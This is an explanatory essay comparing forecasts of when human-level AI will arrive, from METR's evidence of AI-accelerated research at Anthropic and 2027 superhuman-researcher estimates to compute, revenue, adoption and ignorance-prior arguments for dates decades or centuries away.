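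Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI is roughly a doubling of the earlier pace. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that models from July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic said in an early November securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from METR's report that the company has already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

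### The AI Futures Project's forecast

Five days after METR published, the AI Futures Project brought its dates forward. Its main forecast is now for the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher (SAR). If AI causes about 80% of a rise in the pace of progress from 1 to 1.9 times its old level, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.7 times that level. Using that figure, Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI's speedup of research is five months ahead of the schedule in their *AI 2027* scenario.

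They estimated the arrival of a SAR in six ways.

| Method | What it assumes or extends | Date for a SAR |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | AI's judgement about research keeps improving at its recent pace | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | Staff estimates of AI's help keep growing exponentially | Mid 2028 |
| Automation levels | The share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI handles keeps growing | Late 2027 |
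| Uplift per point | Each further point on a capability index brings a larger speed-up | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model | Better software alone is enough to keep progress accelerating | Some time in 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | Only simulations that match METR's finding count | February 2027 |

Research taste is skill in judging which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing. The first method assumes that AI keeps improving at its recent rate, without further acceleration. The later of its two dates allows for uncertainty in the model's other numbers. Most of the simpler methods likewise leave out extra help from future AI, so they are conservative in that respect.

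The labour method, which gives the latest date, extrapolates the speedup that Anthropic's employees report from using AI, assuming it grows exponentially. The project thinks the speedup may grow faster than that, but it also suspects that the employees overestimate how much AI helps them. These two errors would shift the date in opposite directions.

The automation method starts from a graph Anthropic published showing the percentage of its research tasks at each level of automation over time. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated the data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid 2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year.

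The project's fourth method is based on how much extra speed each point on a capability index brings. That amount must have grown recently, and the method assumes it will keep growing linearly. The result is December 2027 if the employees' estimates are accurate, or July if AI gave no meaningful help a year ago and the whole speed-up has happened since.

Davidson's model gives superintelligence in about a year if AI research can keep accelerating through better software alone, but that condition might not hold, and a SAR would have to come first. Davidson is less confident than the project. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) treats METR's findings as strong evidence that full automation of AI research is coming sooner, but only moderate evidence that runaway acceleration would follow.

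The last method uses the full simulation introduced in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). It takes many simulated futures with different assumptions and keeps those in which AI speeds up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026. Their median SAR date is February 2027. The date moves later if the speed-up must also be 1.2 times in May 2026, because a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower than in most of the futures that passed the first filter.

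The filtered result is less reliable than its precise date suggests. In August, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November. Lifland and colleagues are not sure why their model was so far off. Filtering keeps the model's most extreme runs, but it would not correct a mistake that all the runs share.

The six methods are also less independent than they look, because nearly all of them use Anthropic's internal data, METR's analysis of those data, or both. If Anthropic's acceleration turned out to be only 1.3 times, most of the dates would move later.

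All six authors nevertheless expect a SAR to arrive in 2027 if there is no substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35–65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) will exist before 2028. TED-AI would surpass the requirements for human-level AI, so this implies at least a 35–65% chance of human-level AI within about a year.

That forecast also needs an assumption that METR did not test. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that faster AI research shows only that AI is becoming good at AI research. Law, medicine and management may require data that an AI company does not have and can collect only slowly. METR's findings should not change the mind of anyone who already expected AI to stall in those fields. Still, a SAR in 2027 would leave six years to overcome such obstacles before the end of 2033, so the objection weakens a 2027 forecast much more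 than a seven-year one.

### How much is AI contributing?

The 1.7 figure is more significant than it sounds. According to Cotra, to double the overall pace of progress, AI would have to speed up researchers by much more than a factor of two, perhaps by about ten.

AI progress comes from better software and more training compute. If each normally supplies half, and compute keeps growing at its usual rate, software progress has to triple for total progress to double, since 0.5 + 1.5 = 2. If software normally supplies two thirds, it has to improve two and a half times as fast. Cotra allows for uncertainty about the size and cause of the speed-up and uses a range of two to three times.

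Better software in turn depends on researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model that gives the two equal weight, progress rises with the square root of labour, so making software progress two to three times as fast takes four to nine times the labour. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Cotra estimates that after several months, sustaining the faster pace would take about a tenfold uplift in labour, though with wide uncertainty. Anthropic's employees report a similar uplift, of 12-fold.

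The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. Tadepalli notes that the 12-fold figure comes from informal Slack polls in which employees clicked emoji, and METR treats it as very loose evidence. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey in May for its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

Tadepalli also argues that even if AI made researchers only seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI models. Probably few of those researchers would agree. When OpenAI asked its own staff a similar question, the median researcher said they would give up 40% of the team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, to keep the latest AI instead of using GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speed-up of only 1.3 times for individual researchers, and of 1.10 to 1.12 times for overall progress.

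Those figures are probably too low as estimates of AI's total contribution. OpenAI's question compared the latest models with an older one that was already useful, so the answers leave out whatever GPT-5.2 adds over having no AI. The survey also covered a different company. But these differences can't easily explain a gap as large as the one between 1.3 and 12, which suggests that the employees' polls overstate AI's contribution.

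Extra computing power for experiments could account for some of the rest. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but, as Tadepalli points out, not in experimental compute. A model by Greenblatt implies that doubling the growth rate of experimental compute would raise the pace of progress by 24% with no additional help from AI. A company would have good reason to give its researchers more computing power as they became more productive. Tadepalli therefore expects experimental compute to matter about as much as AI's help with the work.

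If Tadepalli is right, the forecasts of a SAR in 2027 are too early, since most of them assume that AI causes most of the acceleration. The dates in the time-horizon table would hardly change, because they depend on how fast AI has been improving, whatever the reason. Forecasts of one or two years require AI to be speeding up research already, while forecasts of five to seven years mostly require existing trends to continue.

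### Tests of AI as a researcher

Google DeepMind's experience seems to differ from Anthropic's. Tadepalli notes that its published results on research automation look closer to OpenAI's than to METR's account of Anthropic. Yet in October 2026 its model Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the public counterpart of Anthropic's internal index. That tied it with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, just below the top score (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

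DeepMind has since caught up with its competitors on many public benchmarks. Tadepalli takes this as evidence that AI's help with research does not yet decide who leads. The evidence is indirect because, as Tadepalli concedes, DeepMind's unreleased models are probably still behind its competitors'.

Epoch AI's researchers also gave six models 11 realistic tasks from their own jobs, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and concluded that AI could not yet replace them, according to Mantell and Stewart.

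All of this is consistent with METR's finding of faster progress. AI can speed up a research team a great deal by writing code and running experiments while people choose the questions and judge the answers. A SAR would also have to choose the questions and judge the answers itself, so forecasts of a SAR in 2027 depend on AI's judgement becoming good enough within about a year.

METR tested judgement directly in its update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks to the time-horizon measurements, and some abilities were still improving exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated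 Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Reinforcement learning has driven much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics, but it is harder to use when nobody can quickly tell a good answer from a bad one. For example, it may take months to learn whether a research direction was the right choice. Forecasters who expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 think AI's judgement on such questions will improve along with its other abilities. A forecaster who expects this to take several more years could still reasonably predict human-level AI by 2033.

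## Why do others expect it to take about thirty years?

Forecasters give dates about thirty years away for several reasons. Some estimated how much computing power human-level AI needs and worked out when it would become affordable. Others point to an ability that people have and AI models lack, or to how little revenue AI brings in compared with what the world's workers earn. A third group expects AI to become very capable quite soon but to take decades to spread through the economy. Of these forecasts, the ones about what AI will be able to do have fared badly in 2026, and several of the people who made them have moved to earlier dates. Forecasts of when AI will be doing most of the world's work have held up better.

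### Matching the brain

In 1999 the inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated the human brain's computing power at about 10^16 operations a second. Kurzweil combined this estimate with Moore's law, which holds that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, and predicted human-level AI in 2029, as Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* recounts. Kurzweil's 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, also predicted a "singularity" in 2045, when machine intelligence would exceed all human intelligence a billion times over. The 2029 date was thirty years away when Kurzweil chose it, and the writer Vernor Vinge had also allowed thirty years for superhuman intelligence in 1993. Kurzweil still predicts 2029, so the forecast now belongs to the near scenario.

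A computer as fast as a brain still needs the right software, and Kurzweil's calculation leaves out what it would take to produce it. In a 2020 report on "biological anchors", Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate how much computation it would take to *train* a human-level AI and when somebody could afford that much.

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Astral Codex Ten's 2026 review of the forecast, describes how Cotra made it. She started from GPT-3, then the most advanced language model, which had taken about 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) to train. She then made several guesses at how much computation it would take to train human-level AI. Some assumed a system with about the computing power of a human brain and differed in how far ahead it would have to plan, from seconds to years. One very high guess, 10^45 FLOP,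 was an estimate of all the computation animal brains have done over the course of evolution. Cotra took a weighted average of the guesses and calculated how long AI companies would need to reach that amount of computation.

The gap was about twelve orders of magnitude, or a factor of a trillion. If the effective computation available for training grows g-fold each year, closing the gap takes 12 / log10(g) years. Effective computation includes gains from better algorithms, since halving the operations needed is equivalent to doubling the number of chips. Cotra expected growth of about 3.6-fold a year, which gives nearly 22 years. Her median was about 2050, later than this simple calculation gives, partly because she expected spending to grow more slowly in later decades.

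Effective computation actually grew about 10.7-fold a year, which would cross the same gap in under 12 years. Cotra predicted the growth in spending and the fall in computing prices quite well, but she underestimated progress in algorithms, which accounted for most of the error. Her main source was a study of image-recognition programs, where the computation needed for a fixed result fell 44-fold in seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year. She lowered this to about 1.3 because she suspected that researchers make faster progress on narrow, well-defined problems. Algorithmic progress for the most advanced AI systems turned out to be about 3-fold a year. Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model originally gave a median of 2043 and gives 2030 with the corrected growth rates.

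The guesses about brains and evolution, which critics mostly attacked, had little effect on the forecast date. A tenfold error in the computation required shifts the date by less than two years at Cotra's growth rate, and by less than one year at the actual rate. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky accepted most of the criticisms but still valued the method as a way to set rough limits on the date. But those limits were also too narrow, because Cotra's report gave less than a 10% chance of human-level AI arriving by the date forecasters now typically expect.

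Cotra has since moved her forecast much earlier than 2050. In 2022 her median was 2040, mainly because she had decided that AI able to automate AI research would be transformative enough, and such an AI should need less training than one that can do every remote job. In January 2026, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, she gave a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated by the end of the year. She also expected the longest 50% time horizon to reach 24 hours by December. By February, METR had estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and in a later post on the blog, *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), Cotra raised her year-end guess to over 100 hours. She thought AI research was much more likely to be fully automated within three to five years than in 2026.

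After six years of growth at 10.7-fold a year, the remaining gap is just under six orders of magnitude. For the same method to still give a date thirty years from now, growth would have to fall to about 1.6-fold a year. If growth fell only to Cotra's original 3.6-fold, a date that late would require human-level AI to need about 10^46 FLOP, ten times her figure for the whole of evolution. Limits on chips and power will probably slow growth at some point, but it would fall to 1.6-fold only if algorithms also nearly stopped improving. It is easier to defend a late date by arguing that more training of the present kind will never be enough.

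### Learning on the job

Dwarkesh Patel made an argument of this kind in a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast. Patel had spent more than a hundred hours trying to get language models to help with the show, for instance by tidying transcripts and picking out clips. The models were fairly good at these jobs from the start but, unlike a human assistant, never got better at them. When Patel corrected a model's writing, it improved for the rest of the session, but the improvement was gone by the next one. Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and writing instructions for the next, a method that would teach nobody to play.

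Researchers call the missing ability continual learning. Patel thought that without it, AI would replace less than a quarter of white-collar employment, even if companies had years to adopt the models of 2025. Patel gave even odds that by 2028 AI would be able to do a small business's taxes from start to finish, and that by 2032 it would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does.

A date of 2032 falls in the near scenario, and the argument leads to a much later date only if the early 2030s pass without a solution. The computation that companies use to train their best models had been growing more than fourfold a year, and Patel argued that this growth could not continue after 2030. Progress would then depend mainly on new algorithms, and researchers would already have found the easy ones. The chance of human-level AI in any given year would therefore drop sharply, and life might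 still be fairly normal in the 2040s.

Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, predicted human-level continual learning in another five to ten years and AGI in a decade or two. Companies were paying experts to help teach models particular skills, such as using a web browser or building a financial model in Excel, which would be a waste of money if models were about to learn such skills by themselves. Patel also described a biologist whose work involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI company could easily train a model to do this, but it would have to repeat the training for another laboratory's slides and for each of the hundred other small tasks in the biologist's day.

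The usual reply was that AI could first automate AI research and then invent continual learning on its own. In December 2025, Patel called this "super implausible". Researchers had been trying to build a general learner for most of a century, and he didn't see how a system that learns less well than a child could succeed where they had failed.

Eleven months later he had changed his mind on this point. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027, mainly because of progress in mathematics. In 2024 the best models could barely solve any problems in a high-school competition. In the autumn of 2026 a model took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar reward. Models made this progress without continual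 learning, and with little sign that they can ask deep questions or found new fields. Patel thinks AI research needs those talents even less than mathematics does, because an AI company mainly wants to know whether a change makes training more efficient, and it can find out by experiment.

Patel thinks the ability still matters. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he points out that a model able to solve Millennium Prize problems still can't edit his videos, and he says AI remains worse than people at almost everything. He expects automated AI researchers to close the gap because methods in AI tend to generalise. For example, engineers developed the transformer, the design behind today's language models, for translation, but it also works for images and much else.

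Continual learning was still unsolved in September 2026, when Patel asked three researchers about it in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026). One of them, Charlie O'Neill of the model-training company Baseten, said that after engineers make a few hundred small updates to a model for a single customer using the standard methods, it begins to lose general abilities. Reinforcement learning does less damage but also adds little new knowledge, according to 张 in *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, a Chinese account of the discussion.

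O'Neill also offered perhaps the best remaining argument for a long wait. Asked why there might be no superintelligence by 2036, he suggested that further progress could require a fundamentally new method, which AI built with today's methods might be unable to invent. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, takes a related view in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026). He predicts that models will be superhuman at the engineering side of AI research within a few years, but doubts that this will make them very different in kind.

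The argument gives a date in the 2050s only if human researchers also miss the new method for decades, while AI runs more and more of their experiments. Continual learning would also have to be necessary. Lambert argued in his newsletter, Interconnects, in reply to Patel's original essay, that it is not, and that larger systems will end up with something indistinguishable from human learning anyway. The mathematical results of 2026 support that reply only for problems with answers that a computer can check. In November, METR failed to get a single useful AI evaluation out of the models it tested, which is some evidence for Patel's earlier view.

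### Earning as much as people

In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Ege Erdil (2025) objected to early dates on different grounds. He argued that forecasters were extrapolating how impressive AI seemed, although nobody knows how impressive a system must be to do all remote work. He preferred to extrapolate AI revenue. American workers earn about $7.4 trillion a year in jobs they could do from home, and Erdil put the worldwide figure at around $20 trillion. AI that did all of this work might bring in a similar amount.

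Erdil used the revenue of NVIDIA, which makes most of the AI industry's chips, as a measure of the industry's income. If NVIDIA's revenue kept growing exponentially, it would reach $20 trillion in seven or eight years. But since early 2023 it had been rising by about the same amount each quarter, and at that pace reaching $20 trillion would take centuries. Erdil expected something in between, with the growth rate falling by about 30% each time revenue doubled.

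An example shows how much depends on that percentage. NVIDIA's revenue in early 2025 was about $150 billion a year, so it would have to double about seven times to reach $20 trillion. Suppose the first doubling takes one year.

| Fall in the growth rate with each doubling | Time for seven doublings |
|---|---|
| None | 7 years |
| 10% | 10 years |
| 20% | 15 years |
| 30% | 26 years |
| 50% (the same amount added every year) | 127 years |

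The scenarios in the table, from the near one to the multi-century one, differ only in the assumed slowdown. Erdil wrote that any allowance for a slowdown leads to a wait of several decades, but a mild slowdown adds only three years in this example, so his forecast requires a fairly severe one. The revenue of internet companies is a precedent for such a slowdown. It doubled every year on average in the 1990s and has doubled at most twice since 2000, after inflation.

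AI companies showed no such slowdown in 2025. The combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI rose from about $4.5 billion a year to $30.5 billion, according to figures Cotra used on Planned Obsolescence. She had predicted $17 billion. The starting figure may have been too low, but even from a higher estimate of $6.4 billion, revenue grew nearly fivefold. But $30.5 billion is less than a six-hundredth of $20 trillion, so there is plenty of time for growth to slow before revenue reaches that level.

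Erdil's second reason for a late date was the cost of running AI. Replacing all remote workers would take a great many computers, whereas Kurzweil had compared one computer with one brain. Erdil estimated 10^15 FLOP per second for a brain, or about 8 × 10^24 for everyone alive. All of NVIDIA's data-centre chips at the end of 2024 could perform about 4 × 10^21, some 2,000 times less. He calculated that after 20 years of improvement in chips at the current rate, $10 trillion a year would buy about ten times the computing power of all human brains.

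This assumes that an AI worker needs about as much computation as a human one. AI needs far less for some tasks, but Erdil expects this advantage to shrink as AI takes on work that human brains do well. Computers are perhaps billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, a thousand times faster at translation and less than ten times faster at researching a report online. Even if he is right, the shortage of chips would only limit how many jobs AI could take over. A single company could still build a human-level AI long before the world had enough chips to use it everywhere.

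Erdil disagreed with the near scenario because he thought AI would not substantially speed up its own development until it had automated much of the economy. In his view, AI research needs experiments and data as well as researchers, and extra researchers cannot replace either. In April 2025 he gave only about a 10% chance that, within the next decade, algorithmic progress would become ten times faster for at least a few months without much growth in the stock of chips.

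METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed counts directly against that last prediction. It would count for less if Tadepalli is right that extra computing power for experiments caused much of the acceleration, because Erdil always expected more chips to help. The shortage of data may also matter less than Erdil thought. In his reply to critics, Patel describes a study he commissioned of training methods since 2019, which found that better data had contributed more than better model designs. But most of the improvement in data came from filtering text and generating new text, which AI researchers do now and AI might be able to do.

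Erdil now works at Google DeepMind and has moved his dates slightly earlier. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a November 2026 discussion with Daniel Kokotajlo, he gave 2040 as his median for full automation. He put the chance that AI research on a fixed supply of chips will set off runaway progress within three years at 10–20%, while Kokotajlo put it at more than 50%. Both thought this disagreement was smaller than it sounds, because even a one-in-five chance is high enough that people should plan for it.

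A median of 2040 is 14 years away, too early for the thirty-year scenario. To forecast thirty years, one would have to expect both that revenue growth will slow, which it has not yet done, and that AI's help with research will soon level off.

### Slow adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, much as electricity did. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes between inventing AI methods, developing products from them, and the spread of those products through the economy. Companies can invent quickly while their customers change slowly. Factory owners needed about forty years to get the full benefit of electric motors, because they first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their workers. In fields such as medicine, where mistakes can kill, AI also has to be shown to work in real use before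 anyone will rely on it.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about adoption does not imply that human-level AI itself is thirty years away, though they do think an AI can do well on tests and still lack much of the practical knowledge that a job requires. Because the argument does not depend on the technology arriving late, results such as the Millennium Prize proof barely affect it.

In his December 2025 essay, Patel called slow adoption an excuse for models that were not good enough. He argued that companies hire new people all the time and that skilled immigrants fit into an economy very quickly. An AI with human abilities should be easier to take on than either, because it could read all of a company's files in minutes and the company could make more copies of one it liked. If Patel is right, AI use will grow slowly until models gain the missing abilities, and then very fast.

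Both explanations fit what has happened so far. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* describes experiments in which AI managers run a real café and shop, dealing with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. Models still struggle with such complicated work. Patel would blame the models, while Narayanan and Kapoor would add that a better manager would still need customers, permits and someone to accept responsibility when things went wrong. Patel's comparison with new employees works best for office jobs in ordinary companies and less well for judges or surgeons, whose jobs the law reserves for qualified people.

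Erdil's dates for AI's abilities are much earlier than his dates for its effect on the whole economy. In early 2025, his median for the first year of American economic growth above 5% was between 2055 and 2060, according to the *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*. That was at least ten years later than his date for the automation of remote work. If he moved the growth date five years earlier, as he did with the automation date, it would still fall in the 2050s.

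The comparison with electricity has one serious weakness, which is that AI with the abilities of a good engineer or manager could do much of the work of reorganizing workplaces itself. Electric motors could not redesign the factories that used them, so their spread depended on how fast people could work out what to do. A thirty-year wait for full automation is still plausible if laws, customers and physical construction limit the pace once such AI exists, but much less plausible if the main delay has been a shortage of skilled people to make the changes.

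## Could it take centuries?

Before large language models became successful, several people who knew AI well expected human-level AI to take a century or more. The economist Robin Hanson based his estimate on the field's rate of progress, the roboticist Rodney Brooks on the difficulty of making a car drive itself, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson on a comparison with unsolved problems in mathematics. (The median researcher in the 2023 survey also put the automation of every occupation after 2100.) Aaronson has since said he was wrong, and Hanson's calculation assumes a steady pace that AI has not kept. Human-level AI could still take centuries, but only if something halted AI research or set it back by generations.

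### Hanson's method

Hanson, an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993, tried at a 2012 AI conference to judge how far the field had come since his early days in it. In *AI Progress Estimate*, he guessed that research on probability, the area he knew best, had covered 5–10% of the distance to human-level ability in twenty years, with no noticeable acceleration. A few colleagues who had worked in the field as long roughly agreed.

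If a field covers a fraction f of the distance in 20 years and continues at the same pace, the whole distance takes 20/f years. That is 400 years for 5% and 200 years for 10%. Since 20 of those years have already passed, 380 or 180 remain.

Until 2017, Hanson kept asking experts in other subfields the same question as he met them. The table shows some of their answers and the date each implies if the pace of progress stays constant.

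| Subfield | Expert and year | Covered in 20 years | Human level reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Claire Cardie, 2013 | 20% | 2093 |
| Knowledge representation | Murray Shanahan, 2012 | 10% | 2192 |
| Analogical reasoning | Melanie Mitchell, 2012 | 5% | 2392 |
| Robotic grasping | Aaron Dollar, 2014 | under 1% | after 3990 |
| Explanations people can follow | Thore Husfeldt, 2017 | under 0.5% | after 5990 |

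The method is attractive because it asks experts about progress they have watched instead of a future they haven't seen. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* takes the median of Hanson's answers and gets 372 years from 2020. But when AI Impacts asked researchers a similar question in its 2016 survey, the median was only 36 years.

Hanson pointed out that he had asked only people with at least 20 years in their subfield. The 2016 survey included eight such people, and their answers implied a date 142 years away, compared with 24 years for those with less than ten years' experience. This gap somewhat undermines the method, however, because newcomers and veterans would arrive at the same date if a subfield moved at a constant pace. Newcomers may overrate the progress they have seen, but the gap would also appear if most of the progress was recent, and 67% of the respondents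 said that their subfield was speeding up.

Acceleration changes the result greatly. The next table assumes that the pace of progress doubles at regular intervals, both during the twenty years the expert looks back on and afterwards.

| Pace of progress | Years left if 5% covered | Years left if 10% covered |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 380 | 180 |
| Doubles every 20 years | 68 | 49 |
| Doubles every 10 years | 39 | 30 |
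| Doubles every 5 years | 21 | 16 |

If the fraction of the way covered doubles every five years, Hanson's 2012 estimate of 5–10% leads to human-level ability between 2028 and 2033. The same estimate of past progress can therefore support either the near scenario or the multi-century one.

The experts Hanson asked in 2012 saw no acceleration. All those who reported one spoke to him in 2014 or later, and those who dated it said it had begun within the previous two to five years. This was around the time deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, came to dominate the field. In 2016 Henry Kautz told Hanson that research on language had come 10% of the way in twenty years, with a noticeable acceleration in the last five. Without the acceleration, it would have reached 15% by now, which is hard to reconcile with a model that can solve a Millennium Prize problem.

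Hanson also assumed that human-level AI would require most subfields to mature separately. He asked about each subfield as people had defined it twenty years earlier, so that nobody could pick out successes in hindsight. This precaution was sensible, but it didn't account for the possibility that one method would advance many subfields together, as language models have done for translation, question answering and programming. The assumption has held up better in robotics, where Dollar's figure for grasping still seems defensible.

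A bigger problem is that nobody has seen human-level AI, so the experts had to guess how much progress it would take in total as well as how much had been made so far. AI Impacts' *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?* also raises the possibility that Hanson may have influenced the experts to agree with him, since he asked them in conversation and their answers matched his own view.

Hanson has kept to late dates. In AI Impacts' 2019 *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he expected at least another century and thought the AI boom looked much like earlier ones. In TheBlaze's *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, he says that AGI "probably won't be here until 2150". He says impressive demonstrations have appeared every decade since 1950, and one of them led him to leave physics for AI in 1983, mistakenly believing that machines would soon surpass people at most kinds of thinking. He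 concludes that "we are quite bad at judging distances in this terrain". If he is right, the experts' estimates of 5% and 10% also deserve little trust.

### Self-driving cars and unsolved problems

For a 2018 book, the writer Martin Ford asked 18 AI experts when human-level AI would arrive. Their average answer was 2099. Brooks said 2200. A year later, in *AGI Has Been Delayed*, he wrote that he wished he had said 2300.

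Brooks argued that a human-level AI should be able to drive, so it could not arrive before cars that drive themselves on any road. Chris Urmson, who had led Google's self-driving project, expected driverless cars to join the traffic gradually over 30 to 50 years. On this argument, human-level AI was at least that far away, and Brooks thought driving was a very low bar compared with human-level intelligence.

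Taken at face value, this puts the earliest date for human-level AI between 2049 and 2069. Brooks adds another century or two because he thinks everything else is so much harder. Urmson's figure also seems to describe how long the cars would take to spread, which is a poor guide to when someone will invent a machine that can drive. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) himself warns against confusing the speed of research with the speed of deployment.

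He was partly right to doubt the cars. Waymo, Google's sister company, ran driverless taxis in five large American cities in 2025, but they still needed remote help from people. When a power cut put out many of San Francisco's traffic lights that December, the cars sent so many requests for human confirmation that the staff fell behind, and stopped cars blocked intersections. This is weak evidence about human-level AI, though, because an AI could do nearly all *cognitive* tasks as well as people and still be unable to handle an intersection where the lights are out.

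In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, a review from mid-2026, Brooks still expects no robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048, and none that understands people as a six-year-old does before 2050. These are earliest dates, so they are consistent with a forecast of either 2060 or 2300. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, from August 2026, Brooks wrote that a new research idea usually takes ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, and sometimes much longer. At twenty years each, a wait of two centuries would require ten new ideas, each of which could start only after the previous one had worked.

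Aaronson (2008) made a vaguer and even later forecast. In *The Singularity Is Far*, a reply to Ray Kurzweil's prediction of a singularity by 2045, he guessed that human-level AI would take "many more centuries or millennia". His main reason came from theoretical computer science, his own field, where researchers can state a problem such as P versus NP precisely and still have no idea how to solve it or how long a solution will take. He had learned to look for easier questions that somebody would have to answer first, and AI seemed to have a great many of them.

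The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky replied in a comment under the essay that Aaronson was mistaking his ignorance of how to build AI for knowledge that it was far away. Yudkowsky wrote that flight and atomic energy had looked fifty years away or impossible even when they were five years away.

Aaronson came to agree. In *On being wrong about AI* (December 2023), he wrote that he had meant "thousands of years, for all I know" to express radical uncertainty, but that in practice he had demanded proof only from people who expected dramatic change, and none from those who expected things to stay the same. In his defence, he added that hardly any AI experts had foreseen what neural networks would do either.

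By September 2026 he had gone much further. An OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow and the kind of problem he had once used to illustrate how far away AI might be. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) then wrote that the Singularity "has already started", though very unevenly. He does not expect anyone to need him to prove a theorem again.

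### Putting numbers on ignorance

Someone who has no idea when human-level AI will arrive still needs some probability for it. In a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson proposed semi-informative priors, which are probabilities based only on very general facts. The most important is that people have been trying to build human-level AI since 1956 and have not succeeded.

The simplest version treats each year of research as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. Each failed year lowers the estimate of that chance. If a forecaster would have given the first year a 1/m chance of success, then after n failed years the next year's chance is 1/(m + n). The chance that the next N years all fail is (m + n − 1) / (m + n + N − 1).

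A rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace sets m at 2, which would have meant even odds of success in the field's first year. Davidson thought this absurdly high and looked at how often ambitious research programmes succeed. He chose a central value of 300 and a range of 100 to 1,000. The table applies the formula at the end of 2026, after 70 failures.

| Chance given to the first year | Arrival by 2100 | Arrival in 2101–2200 | Arrival after 2200 |
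|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 51% | 20% | 29% |
| 1 in 100 | 30% | 20% | 49% |
| 1 in 300 | 17% | 15% | 68% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6% | 8% | 86% |

On Davidson's central value the twenty-second century gets 15% of the probability, and about two thirds falls later still. The median is 369 years away, in 2395. (Its closeness to the 2392 that AI Impacts calculated from Hanson's experts is a coincidence.)

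Davidson did not think calendar years were the best unit, because far more people and computers work on AI now than in 1956. He also defined trials by the amount of research and of computing power, and his overall central estimates were about 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. The unit can matter a lot. If a trial is the amount of research done in an average year since 1956, and every year from 2027 contains five such trials, the chance of arrival by 2100 rises from 17% to 50%.

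The method deliberately ignores what AI can do, so it gives a reasonable starting estimate but a poor final one. With m at 300, it gives human-level AI only a 1.9% chance of arriving in the next seven years. But if the results of recent years were 50 times likelier if human-level AI is at most seven years away than if it is further off, Bayes' rule would raise that 1.9% to 49%. A forecaster who still expects centuries on these grounds has to believe that a decade of results contains almost no information about how much is left to do.

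### Chalmers's loose bounds

The philosopher David Chalmers allowed centuries for a different reason. His 2010 paper, *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, was the first comprehensive treatment of the subject in a respected philosophy journal, according to Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*. Chalmers argued in three steps:

1. Human-level AI will exist within centuries.
2. Within decades of that, there will be AI more intelligent than any human, which he called AI+.
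3. Within years of AI+, there will be AI++, which exceeds the most intelligent human by as much as that human exceeds a mouse.

Each step holds only if no "defeater" gets in the way, such as a disaster or a decision not to build the thing.

Chalmers supported the first step by arguing that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to emulate it, and that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers should be able to produce it too. For the second, he argued that people will probably build human-level AI by a method they can keep improving. The third step follows because an AI better than people at designing AI should be able to design something better than itself.

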